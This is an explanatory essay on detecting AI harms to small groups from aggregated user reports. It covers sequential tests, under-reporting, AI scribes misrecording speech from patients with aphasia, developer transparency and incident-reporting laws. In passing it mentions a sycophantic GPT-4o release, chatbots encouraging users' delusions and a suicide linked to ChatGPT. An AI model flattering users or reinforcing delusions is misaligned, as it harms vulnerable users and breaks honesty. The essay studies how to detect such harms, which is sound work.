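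A high ratio can mean that the group suffers more harm, that its members report harm more readily, or both. Suppose the product has a million users and harms 1% of them, or 10,000 people. If there is one report for every ten people harmed, the developer receives 1,000 reports. The group has 20,000 users, and the product harms 1.4% of them, or 280 people. They send one report for every eight people harmed, which makes 35 reports, or 3.5% of the total. Since the group makes up 2% of users, its ratio is 1.75. Its risk of harm is 1.4 times the average, and its reporting rate is 1.25 times the average.

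The same holds for any numbers. By Bayes' rule, the group's share of the reports divided by its base share equals the group's reporting rate divided by the overall reporting rate. Each reporting rate is the risk of harm multiplied by the number of reports per harmed person. Therefore

ratio = relative risk × relative readiness to report

An analyst usually can't observe the readiness to report, but can assume an upper limit for it, *b*. The relative risk must then be at least the ratio divided by *b*. If no group reports more than 1.25 times as readily as average, a ratio of 1.75 means the group's risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

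The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. If the group might report harm twice as readily as average, a ratio of 1.75 could mean its risk is slightly below average. A ratio of 1 also doesn't show that a group is safe, because its members may suffer four times as much harm as average and report it a quarter as readily.

Dai and colleagues also derive a lower limit for the actual rate of harm in a flagged group:

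rate of harm ≥ (β − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

Here *h* is how often harmed members of the group report and *f* is how often unharmed members do, both as multiples of the average reporting rate. In the paper's example, β is 1.5, *h* is 2 and *f* is 1, so the product harms at least half of the group. But an *h* of 2 seems far too low for most products. When harm is rare, most users have nothing to report, and the few who do will report many times as often as the average user. With *h* at 50 and the other values unchanged, the minimum share of the group harmed falls to about 1%.

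### Checking reports as they come in

Reports arrive one at a time, and whoever collects them will want to check for patterns long before the last one arrives. Checking after every report with an ordinary statistical test is very likely to produce a false alarm eventually. Dai and colleagues therefore use *sequential tests*, which keep the total risk of a false alarm below a limit, α (alpha), no matter how often anyone checks.

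Their sequential Z-test counts the reports from each group and flags a group when its count reaches

*t* × β × base share + *C* × √(2.07 × *t* × ln(*k* × (2 + log₂ *t*)² / α))

where *t* is the total number of reports so far and *k* is the number of groups. The part before the plus sign is the count to expect if the group's share of reports is exactly β times its base share. The rest is an allowance for chance. In the strict version of the test, *C* is 1/2 and the limit on false alarms holds for any number of reports. In the approximate version, which the paper calls asymptotic, *C* is √(β × base share × (1 − β × base share)). This is much lower for a small group, so the test is faster, but its limit on false alarms is reliable only when there are many reports. Dai and colleagues ignore any alarm from it before the 25th report, or the 50th in harder cases.

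Their other test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that each new report will come from the group. The group has a base share of 10% and β is 2, so the bets should be fair if the group sends 20% of the reports. A medium-sized bet might multiply the gambler's money by 1.4 if the report comes from the group and by 0.9 if it doesn't. If the group sends 20% of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, and the gambler can't expect to gain. If it sends 40%, the average multiplier is 1.1. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in twenty, so a gambler who reaches $20 has good evidence that the group sends more than 20% of the reports. The test adjusts the size of its bets as it goes.

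To limit false alarms across many groups, Dai and colleagues divide α by the number of groups, so with 100 groups the gambler has to reach $2,000 instead of $20. Because the winnings multiply, the number of reports needed grows much more slowly than this threshold. It also grows slowly with the Z-test. Suppose a group with a base share of 10% sends 40% of the reports, β is 2 and α is 5%. The approximate version needs about 60 reports if this is the only group and about 100 if it is one of 100 groups.

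### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried the tests on a known case. Covid-19 vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men. Doctors first noticed individual cases in early 2021, and researchers later confirmed the pattern using reports in the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Dai and colleagues took the myocarditis reports in the order they arrived, divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and set β to 2 and α to 10%. The table shows how many reports each test needed and the date in 2021 when it would have raised the alarm.

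| Group | Approximate Z-test | Strict Z-test | Betting-style test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 18–29 | 34 (22 February) | 69 (28 March) | 61 (23 March) |
| Boys aged 12–17 | 256 (10 May) | 530 (30 May) | 241 (8 May) |

All three tests flagged young men first. They flagged the boys later, partly because the US didn't authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May. When Dai and colleagues raised β to 3, the betting-style test still flagged young men after 80 reports.

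These results are impressive, but the conditions were unusually good. Dai and colleagues knew which side effect to look for, although they reasonably argue that the early cases would have suggested it. Vaccine manufacturers and health professionals have to report certain problems to VAERS, so it doesn't rely only on voluntary reports. The reports record age and sex, and the government tracks how many people of each age and each sex get vaccinated. But it didn't publish figures for combinations of age and sex, so Dai and colleagues estimated them. For example, they multiplied the share of vaccinated people aged 18–29 by the share who were men.

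The mortgage example is harder and closer to a dispute about an AI system. It uses 2019 data from three large American lenders, with about 183,000 rejected applications. The harm is the rejection of someone whose debts were low relative to their income. Dai and colleagues formed 115 groups of applicants by race, sex and age. They had no real reports about these loans, so they simulated reports in three scenarios. Applicants with healthy finances reported most often in one scenario and least often in another, and every rejected applicant reported in the third.

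With β at 1.2, the betting-style test needed between 403 and 638 reports on average to flag a group, depending on the scenario. The flagged groups' true risks of harm were about 1.65 to 1.7 times the average. With β at 1.8, the test needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 reports. At this setting, the strict Z-test never raised an alarm in the scenario where financially healthy applicants reported most, even after 40,000 reports.

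The approximate Z-test was faster, but uneven reporting skewed its results more easily. When financially weak applicants made most of the complaints and β was 1.6, the groups it flagged first had an average risk of only 1.05 times the norm. The simulation also casts doubt on the assumption that no group reports more than 1.25 times as readily as average. Even in the most favourable scenario, one group reported 1.4 times as readily as average, and in the least favourable, one reported 2.7 times as readily.

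### How many reports a small group needs

None of these examples involved a very small group. Men aged 18–29 make up about a tenth of American adults, and Dai and colleagues excluded any group that made up less than 0.1% of mortgage applicants. They point out that if two groups are over-represented to the same degree, the tests will flag the larger one first.

The Z-test formula shows how large the difference is. Suppose a group sends four times as many reports as its base share would suggest, there are 100 groups, β is 2 and α is 5%. The table gives the approximate number of reports at which the group's expected count reaches the threshold.

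| Base share | Reports needed, approximate test | Of these, from the group | Reports needed, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| 1% | 1,300 | 51 | 17,000 |
| 0.1% | 13,500 | 54 | 1.8 million |
| 0.01% | 140,000 | 56 | 190 million |

In the approximate test, a group has to send around 40 to 56 reports whatever its size, so a small group takes longer to send enough. The betting-style test is also slow for small groups. For a base share of 0.1%, it would need about 9,800 reports even with the best permitted bets from the start.

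A more extreme harm takes fewer reports to detect. If the group with a base share of 0.1% sent ten times its share of reports, the approximate test would flag it after about 800 reports, only eight of them from the group. With so few reports from the group, the test's limit on false alarms is not very reliable, but eight similar complaints would still be a good reason to investigate.

Whether it is realistic to collect 13,500 reports depends on who collects them. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied feedback from doctors in a large American hospital system who used a scribe called Abridge. In about 16 months, the doctors sent written feedback on 467 of 50,123 consultations, or 0.93%. At that rate, the hospital system would need nearly 40 years to collect 13,500 reports. With the same share of visits reported, a scribe company that processes as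 many visits as Nabla could collect them in about four months. Pooling reports across hospitals therefore matters much more for small groups than for large ones.

### Finding the base share

The method also requires the base share, and the developer of a chatbot rarely knows what share of its users have a given disability. The share of the whole population is a poor substitute, because people whom a chatbot serves badly may have stopped using it, while blind people may use image descriptions far more than others. Suppose a developer believes a group makes up 0.1% of its users when the true figure is 0.3%. If the group suffers and reports harm at the average rate, it will send 0.3% of the reports. The developer will calculate a ratio of 3 and may conclude that its model harms these people three times as often as others.

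Dai and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that standard estimation techniques can handle. That is plausible for vaccines and loans, where somebody records who received them, but less so for a chatbot whose developer doesn't ask users about disability. The developer could survey a random sample of users, but it would need about 400,000 honest answers to estimate a share of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value. A rough estimate takes far fewer, and the developer could allow for the uncertainty by choosing a higher β.

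A hospital is in a better position, because it can count how many of the consultations that used the scribe involved patients with aphasia.

A developer that can't find the base share can still compare a group's share of reports over time. Suppose people who mention a stutter send 0.2% of the reports before a model update and 0.8% afterwards. If their base share and readiness to report haven't changed, both cancel out of the comparison. This method can show that an update made things worse for the group, but not that the model has always worked badly for it.

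Groups don't have to be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest testing whether one batch of a medicine produces more reports than others. An AI developer could run the same test on model versions, languages or the products people use to reach the model. It can often get the base shares for these groups from its own records.

### Harms that nobody reports

Most harms never lead to a report. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared official reports with the side effects found through intensive monitoring. In the median study, 94% of the side effects went unreported. Even for specific serious reactions, the median was 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. The national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of them.

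If every group under-reports to the same degree, the ratio stays the same and the test only takes longer. If 6% of harmed people report, a group with a base share of 0.1% would reach the required 54 reports after about 900 of its members had been harmed. Under-reporting is more damaging when it differs between groups, because it can hide a disparity completely.

Some groups are probably more likely to report harms than others. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, reviewed 13 studies of why patients don't report side effects. The three that found a link with education all found that better-educated patients were more likely to report. Single studies found the same for people with higher incomes and people in cities. The results for age were mixed. In ten studies, patients didn't know that they could report,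 why it mattered or how to recognise a side effect. Others thought reporting took too much time, or complained that nobody had responded to earlier reports.

These studies didn't look at disability, but several of the reasons, such as the effort involved, would apply more strongly to someone with aphasia. Correcting for unequal reporting also can't recover errors that people are unable to notice.

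Doctors could report on their patients' behalf, but they have their own reasons not to. *Medical practitioners' perceptions of adverse event reporting for rare diseases* (2026) lists time pressure, burdensome forms, worries about confidentiality and fear of repercussions. In the study of Abridge, 415 of the 470 doctors sent no written feedback. Some may have had nothing to report, but Dai, Huang and colleagues point out that doctors may also correct an error without reporting it. Fox and colleagues found failures serious enough to report in nearly a third of the notes they audited. Those notes came from different consultations and possibly different products, so the results aren't directly comparable, but it is hard to believe that fewer than 1% of Abridge's notes contained anything worth reporting.

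A few frequent reporters can also skew the results. One doctor wrote 151 of the 467 comments. When the researchers sorted the safety-related comments by topic, 17% fell into a cluster about sleep medicine, which seems to have come mostly from a single sleep specialist. The scribe may really have performed poorly in sleep medicine, or other specialists may have had the same trouble without reporting it. Counting each reporter only once per problem would limit any one person's influence, but it would also discard evidence from a specialist who sees many patients with the same rare condition.

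In its first pass, the software also set aside 148 of the 467 comments as noise because they didn't fit any cluster, though many of them clearly concerned safety. This matters for small groups because a single comment about a patient with an unusual condition could easily be set aside in the same way.

### What changes people's readiness to report

People's willingness to report can also change over time. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, which examined nearly 21,000 German reports, explains that it can depend on the patient's age, media attention, how new the drug is and legal requirements. Nobody can separate these effects for a particular drug. According to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (2026), the public reported more non-serious reactions when EU rules changed to let patients report directly. An analyst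 who knew only the totals might have thought that medicines had become more dangerous.

AI developers should expect the same. After newspapers covered chatbots and delusions, people with bipolar disorder and their families had a new reason to report bad conversations. If the coverage made them four times as likely to report, their ratio would rise to 4 even if their risk was average.

If a stroke charity, for example, encourages its members to report problems with AI scribes, the developer will learn about errors it would otherwise have missed. But the group's share of the reports will also rise, so comparing it with the group's base share will no longer mean much. The charity could avoid this problem by recruiting people with and without aphasia and asking all of them to check their notes. Such a survey would give a better estimate of the difference between the two groups than volunteered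 reports can.

Researchers have only started to study reporting behaviour for AI. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation: Mechanism Design & Modeling Considerations*, a short account of work in progress, discusses how to reward people for useful reports and how to draw conclusions from reports that aren't a random sample. These problems are connected because rewards affect who reports. A reward for reports that prove correct would attract people who can prove their case, such as chatbot users with a saved conversation, but would do little to attract a patient whose clinic has deleted the recording.

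### Proposals for a public reporting system

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose something like VAERS for AI systems. Anyone affected by a particular system could report a bad experience. Somebody would analyse the reports together as they came in, and certain findings would trigger action, such as an investigation or a return to an older model. News-based incident databases don't fit this proposal because they collect separate events involving many different systems. Nor do schemes that pay people to find flaws, if they only deal with reports one by one.

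The proposal lets people other than users file reports. Patients as well as doctors could report on a scribe, and users' relatives could report on a chatbot. This would help detect harms to people whom other channels miss, such as the man with aphasia and users whose delusions a chatbot encourages.

Dai, Raji and colleagues argue that reports need to be analysed together, and they compare VAERS with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank, which has to respond. This helps individual customers, but as far as the researchers know, patterns in the database haven't led to enforcement or new laws, even though academics have found worrying ones. Analysts search VAERS for side effects that people report unusually often, and have found several that doctors now take into account. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because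 a vaccine is a single product with a recognisable set of side effects, while the complaints cover many banks and many kinds of dispute.

The proposal also draws on two projects that gathered data from volunteers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked people to install a browser extension and record the YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube's algorithm had recommended a disproportionate share of those videos, and people who didn't speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything. The other project, FairFare, collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers. Its statistics helped drivers organise and influenced legislation.

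People already do some of this informally on social media. When OpenAI released its sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so many people posted examples that the company was almost certain to notice. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that this worked because the problem affected nearly everyone and made for funny or shocking posts. If a chatbot misread messages from people with aphasia, far fewer people would be affected, and their posts would not be funny or shocking. But public posts can sometimes reveal less obvious patterns too. In another study they describe, posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support on a ChatGPT forum increased substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and an analyst could have spotted the trend almost as it happened.

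The developer, a deployer or an outside organisation could run such a system. A developer knows when it updated its model and can fix what it finds, though it could keep the findings to itself. An outside organisation can go to the press or the courts, but it knows little beyond what people write in their reports. For harms to small groups, a large hospital system may be the best place to start, because its records contain the base shares. It would still have to combine its counts with those of other hospitals to have enough reports.

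### False reports and other objections

People can lie in reports or coordinate to submit many at once, as online crowds already do when they flood films and games with bad reviews. Dai, Raji and colleagues take seriously the possibility that false or careless reports could make the data useless.

Small groups are especially easy to impersonate. Suppose a system has received 1,000 reports and runs the approximate Z-test with the same settings as before. A group with a base share of 0.1% would normally have sent one of them. The test flags the group at ten, so nine false reports are enough. Flagging a group with a base share of 10% would take about 180 false reports. The strict test would flag the smaller group only after about 80 false reports, but that test also needs 1.8 million reports to detect a real fourfold excess. An administrator can't make the test both quick and hard to fool for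 a very small group using the counts alone.

Dai, Raji and colleagues reply that nobody will know how serious the problem is until somebody runs a real system, and that the system's design can reduce the problem. The administrator could check a sample of the reports, ask for the conversation in question or reward only reports that prove correct. Checking is practical for a small group because there are few reports. If there are ten, someone can read them all and phone the people who sent them, unless reports must be anonymous. But anonymity may matter most to people who are reporting on their own employer or would rather not reveal a diagnosis.

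Another objection is that too few people would take part. A button inside the product would reach more people than a website they have to find, but it would reach only users. To reach patients, a clinic could print a link on the summary it gives each of them, and a phone number for those who find writing difficult. The drug-safety evidence suggests that even a good system would miss most harms, so low participation is more a limit on what the reports can prove than a reason not to collect them.

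Another problem is that many outside audits depend on money from charitable foundations, and projects often end when the funding does. UberCheats, a browser extension that checked whether drivers were being underpaid, no longer exists. Closing a reporting system after two years would most hurt a group that needs longer than that to produce 50 reports.

### Acting before the numbers are conclusive

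Developers can make some repairs without a statistical test. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how the team behind a scribe called Hyperscribe handled just over 100 comments from clinicians in about three months, linking each to an internal investigation. Some comments led to software changes, such as rewriting the model's instructions so that it would distinguish past medication orders from current ones. Others turned out to be misunderstandings. One was about information from one patient appearing in another's record, and the team hadn't found the cause.

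Fixing the medication error did not require knowing how common it was or whether it affected one group more than another. The same would be true of an invented sentence if the clinic still had the recording. The test by Dai and colleagues is for cases such as a rejected loan or a low score in a job test, where no single report proves anything and only a comparison between groups can reveal the harm.

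Even then, a flag doesn't show whether the cause is the model, the product around it or a change in who reports. Dai and colleagues suggest treating a flag as a reason to investigate, and the reports provide good material for an audit. If five patients with aphasia report invented sentences, a scribe company can record volunteers with aphasia, including long pauses like those in the reports, and measure the error rate directly without waiting for more reports.

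## Who has reason to look, to report and to repair

A scribe company would have to pay to test its product on recordings of volunteers with aphasia, and the test might reveal an unwelcome error rate. Whether anyone runs such a test and passes on the result depends largely on what they stand to gain or lose.

### Developers

A small group brings in little money. Suppose a product earns $100 million a year and the group makes up 0.1% of its customers. If they pay as much as everyone else, they bring in $100,000 a year. If bad service drives away a tenth of them, the developer loses $10,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for much testing. Harm to the man at the clinic may cost the developer nothing, because he isn't a customer.

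This is an inference, and there is some evidence against it. OpenAI worked to improve ChatGPT's answers to people with signs of psychosis or mania, although they are a tiny share of its users. But by then it also faced a lot of press coverage and a lawsuit over a death. Its response is good evidence that a developer will work on a harm to a small group when the harm is severe and well known, but weak evidence of what a developer would do about a false line in a medical note.

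A developer that documents a harm also creates evidence for anyone who sues it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, suggest that this is one reason companies publish less about their models' risks than about their capabilities. Of the 13 developers they examined, 12 had published evaluations of capabilities, but only four had evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. The explanation for this gap is an inference. Good capability scores are also useful advertising, which could produce the same gap even if nobody ever sued.

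In the Raine lawsuit, the family uses OpenAI's own records against it. If OpenAI's systems did flag Adam Raine's messages about self-harm, the company will have a harder time arguing that it couldn't have known. Not looking for harms is risky too, since a plaintiff can argue that a careful company would have looked. Nobody seems to have measured which of these risks developers worry about more.

### What developers publish after release

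The transparency index scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses. These are the scores for the three groups of questions most relevant to what happens after release.

| Developer | Monitoring after release | Impact | Usage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 86% | 80% |
| Writer | 86% | 86% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 71% | 71% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 71% | 14% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 57% | 29% | 60% |
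| Amazon | 57% | 0% | 20% |
| Google | 43% | 29% | 0% |
| Mistral | 43% | 14% | 0% |
| Meta | 29% | 14% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 29% | 20% |
| Alibaba | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 43% | 29% | 25% |

Even the high scores reveal little about harm to small groups. The monitoring questions cover rewards for reported flaws, a process for disclosing flaws, legal action against good-faith researchers, security incidents, misuse, coordination with governments, and user feedback. A patient's complaint about a false note would most naturally count as user feedback, which only one of the seven questions covers. The impact questions cover who uses the model, in which products, and what benefits it brings, but not harm.

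The index also gives a point to a developer that admits it lacks some information and names the party that has it. IBM and Writer disclosed that they lack information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. Their high scores may therefore partly reflect such admissions.

The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some companies stopped disclosing some information, but the size of the fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the 100 questions were new and Wan and colleagues had made others stricter.

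The 2025 edition seems to be the latest, but newer reviews describe similar gaps. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers 13 organisations and more than 150 documents. It found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI, but still doesn't know how common harms are. It also found that companies put more effort into collecting feedback about security than about broader safety concerns. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the standardised data needed to track fairness over time doesn't exist.

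### Deployers and affected people

A clinic that reports a false note also reveals that its own doctor signed it. The evidence that this deters clinics is mostly indirect, and nobody has counted the reports they decided not to send. Participants in NIST's workshops mentioned a lack of incentives to report incidents, and hospitals reportedly delete transcripts partly because patients could use them in malpractice suits. Confidentiality is a better-documented obstacle, because it appears in the privacy promises that companies like Nabla make to their customers.

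Deployers can also have a reason to report. If the fault lies in the model, a clinic that has complained about it in writing is in a better position when a patient sues. This too is an inference, and it applies only if the clinic suspects the model.

The patient's report to the developer would mainly help future patients, since the clinic can correct his note without the developer. He would have to reveal his aphasia for the report to be useful, and few reporting systems would let him stay anonymous. The effort of reporting and the lack of replies discourage some patients from reporting side effects. They probably discourage reports about AI too, but the evidence comes only from medicine.

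Advocacy groups can divide the work among many members, and they have a clear interest in the result. Their main problem is money. The American Foundation for the Blind needed a grant from the Ford Foundation for its survey, and an organisation for people with a rarer condition may have no paid researchers.

### Pressure in the other direction

Some companies disclose much more than others, so the general incentives leave them considerable choice. In the transparency index, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 out of 100. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. The higher scores could partly reflect effort, since all four developers prepared their own reports for the index and most other companies did not. But Google and OpenAI also prepared reports, and they scored only 41 and 35.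 Questions from customers probably do lead developers to disclose more, but customers would have to ask about small groups in particular.

Reputation seems to have a more limited effect. Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, ranking models by how well they serve disabled people might improve the worst models without giving any developer a reason to excel.

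Disability discrimination law gives employers a direct reason to check their tools. The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, even if the employer didn't intend this. But enforcement depends mainly on complaints and lawsuits, and a rejected applicant rarely has the evidence to bring one. The risk of liability can also discourage a company from keeping the statistics that would reveal a disparity.

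Governments can demand accessible products when they buy them, as Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to do. A product that relies on speech for input, for example, must also offer a way to operate it without speaking. This protects the person operating the product, who in the case of an AI scribe is the doctor. A federal clinic could therefore buy a scribe that meets the rule but still produces false notes about patients with aphasia.

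Rewards for reporting flaws mostly benefit security researchers. These rewards work best for a flaw that one person can reproduce on demand, such as a way around a safeguard. An error that appears in 2% of recordings from one group is harder to demonstrate.

Researchers who test models also need to know that the developer won't sue them or close their accounts. A developer earns a point on the index for disclosing its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers, even if it promises them little. Five of the 13 developers disclosed that they give outside researchers free credits to use their models, but most of the developers Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms that may restrict benchmarking. The audits of disability described earlier went ahead anyway, but it's impossible to know how many other audits didn't go ahead.

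### Which laws require a report

A harm can be spread thinly across a group. For example, a speech model might add a false sentence to the notes of 2,000 patients with aphasia without seriously hurting any of them. Software for screening job applications might give slightly lower scores to people who mention a disability, causing 200 of them to miss out on interviews.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | False notes | Lower job scores |
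|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main rules delayed to December 2027 or to 2028 | Probably no report | Report possible, if someone establishes discrimination |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | In force | Probably no report | Report possible, if someone traces the discrimination to the model |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No report | No report |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Take effect in January 2027 | Report very unlikely | Report very unlikely |
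| Colorado's 2024 law | Repealed before its duties applied | Probably no report | Report required once discovered |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it | No report | No report |

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that sells a high-risk system has to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in the European Commission's draft guidance (2025), includes "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health" and "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The definition sets no minimum number of victims, so one serious injury counts. It also doesn't allow small harms to be added together, so 2,000 minor errors in medical records don't count as a serious injury.

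The clause on fundamental rights is another possible basis for reporting. EU law forbids employers to discriminate against disabled people, so the lower job scores could qualify even though few people were affected. The false notes might qualify because EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate. That argument seems a stretch, but DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined. In either case, someone has to discover the pattern before it can be reported, which for the job scores means comparing disabled applicants with others.

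The Act has a separate category for a "widespread infringement", which is conduct that breaks EU law and "has harmed or is likely to harm the collective interests of individuals" in several countries. This category comes closest to describing a thinly spread harm, but it wouldn't cover a product that works badly for a small group without breaking the law.

Most of these rules will have little effect for now. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. According to National Law Review, they will apply to uses such as hiring, education and credit from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2028. A scribe that only takes notes may not count as high-risk.

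Once the rules apply, an employer that uses a high-risk system will have to monitor it and tell its provider immediately about any serious incident. For the screening software, the provider is usually the software company, so the information may still not reach the model's developer. Affected people can complain to a national authority under Article 85 if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act, but a patient would first have to know that AI was involved. The authority has to take complaints into account, but the article doesn't require it to investigate or provide a remedy.

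Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, a duty that Freshfields points out is separate from the one for high-risk systems. The deadlines include 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health or a breach of fundamental rights, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A suicide that ChatGPT appears to have contributed to could therefore require a report. Whisper is probably too small for the duty to apply.

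A voluntary code of practice explains how these developers can comply, including by looking for incidents in sources such as news reports and incident databases, and by making it easier for deployers and users to report them. These steps could uncover cases that don't appear in a developer's own logs, but the developer still has to report only the serious ones. By late 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were among those that had not signed.

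The AI laws in **California, New York and Illinois** are aimed at disasters. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", such as death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Even if all 2,000 patients had been seriously injured, the harm might not qualify, because it happened in 2,000 separate consultations.

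New York's RAISE Act also requires reports of critical safety incidents, but within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor who checks a company's plans for preventing catastrophes has no particular reason to examine how its model handles speech from people who stutter.

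Colorado's first AI law came much closer to covering thin harms. *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) required a deployer that discovered algorithmic discrimination to tell the attorney general within 90 days. A developer had to warn the attorney general and the deployers it knew of within 90 days of discovering the discrimination or receiving a credible report of it from a deployer. The law set no minimum number of victims or level of injury, so the lower job scores would have been reportable as soon as someone discovered them.

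A duty to report harms can discourage companies from looking for them. The 2024 law partly dealt with this by expecting deployers to review each high-risk system every year. Companies that did so and met the law's other conditions would have gained some legal protection, because they would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care.

This approach was never tested because the legislature delayed the duties and then replaced the law in May 2026, before they applied. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contains no duty to report discrimination to anyone. As of May, a lawsuit by x.AI could still delay the new law's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

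Under the new law, if an automated tool materially influences a decision to reject a job applicant, the employer has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The employer must also tell the applicant how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, as far as the employer knows them. The applicant can ask for a human to reconsider the decision, where this is commercially reasonable. An applicant in Colorado may therefore be able to get the version information that Fox and colleagues couldn't get for three medical scribes. But the developer named may be the software company rather than the maker of the underlying model.

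Developers have to tell deployers about known limitations and significant updates, but deployers otherwise don't have to tell developers about failures. The law also doesn't treat a company as a developer if it had no actual knowledge that someone built its component into a decision-making tool. A company that makes general-purpose models may therefore take on new duties by learning how its customers use them, which gives it a reason not to ask.

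Clinics covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, are mostly exempt and only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the state's law department to implement the act in its first fiscal year, assuming this would take two fifths of one person's time. With so little staff, the department is unlikely to look for harms that nobody has complained about.

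### Limits on recording disability and health

Anyone who wants to compare a group with other people has to know who belongs to it. Under EU data protection law, health information is a special category that companies may not process unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A clinic may record that a patient has aphasia in order to treat him, but that doesn't automatically allow a scribe company to use the diagnosis to test its software.

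The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The July 2026 amendments moved this exception to a new Article 4a, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the change as an extension of the legal basis for such work. The first condition, set out in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*, is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. A company working on aphasia could make a good case that it meets this condition, because synthetic speech may not reproduce the pauses that cause the errors.

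The EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for the exception to stay narrow and well safeguarded, National Law Review reports. Under the Act's 2024 version, a company also couldn't share the data with others and had to delete it after correcting the bias. Such conditions protect patients, but they make it harder to combine records from several clinics, which is often the only way to get enough cases. The exception permits testing but doesn't require it, so a company that would rather not know about a bias can choose not to test for it.

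Within these limits, the clinic or the scribe company can make the comparison itself and send the developer only the totals, which usually aren't personal data unless the group is so small that they identify someone. A developer can also recruit volunteers who agree to the use of their recordings. But to discover an unexpected group, an analyst would want to search many kinds of personal information at once, and it is hard to argue that any one kind is strictly necessary.

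### What each remedy would change

Contracts could make feedback a normal part of using a model. A developer could offer deployers a discount for checking a sample of outputs each month and sending back the error counts, with the model version and the group concerned. The discount would repay deployers for some of the work, and leaving patient data out of the counts would avoid most of the confidentiality problem. Deployers would still fear being blamed. Colorado's new law holds developer and deployer each liable for their own share of the fault for discrimination, and voids contract terms that protect either from that liability. That gives each a reason to warn the other in writing, because a company that ignored a warning will look more at fault.

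Legal protection for reports would address the fear more directly. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 already gives hospitals similar protection for medical errors. The reports they prepare for patient safety organisations are confidential, and courts usually can't use them as evidence. Extending this to AI errors might persuade more clinics to report them. But an injured patient could lose access to useful evidence, so the protection should cover the report and not the underlying records, as the 2005 law does.

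Employees need a different kind of protection. SB 53 protects some workers at AI companies who report catastrophic dangers, but an engineer who notices that a model works poorly for people with aphasia would have to rely instead on more general employment law.

Developers could also pay advocacy groups to run audits. To tell a 5% failure rate from a 1% one, an auditor needs about 280 independent recordings from each of two groups. At the $150 that CommunicationFIRST paid each participant, 560 people would cost $84,000, plus staff. A company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in New York's law, could afford that far more easily than a small charity could. But a group that depends on a developer for money may soften its findings. A contract that lets the group publish whatever it finds would help. A shared fund that several developers pay into would also help, because no single company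 could then cut off a critic's funding.

This remedy relies least on patients noticing errors or clinics admitting them. It also produces a failure rate that the developer can measure again after a repair. But a developer has to agree to pay for it, and the revenue calculation suggests that many won't unless a regulator or a large customer insists.

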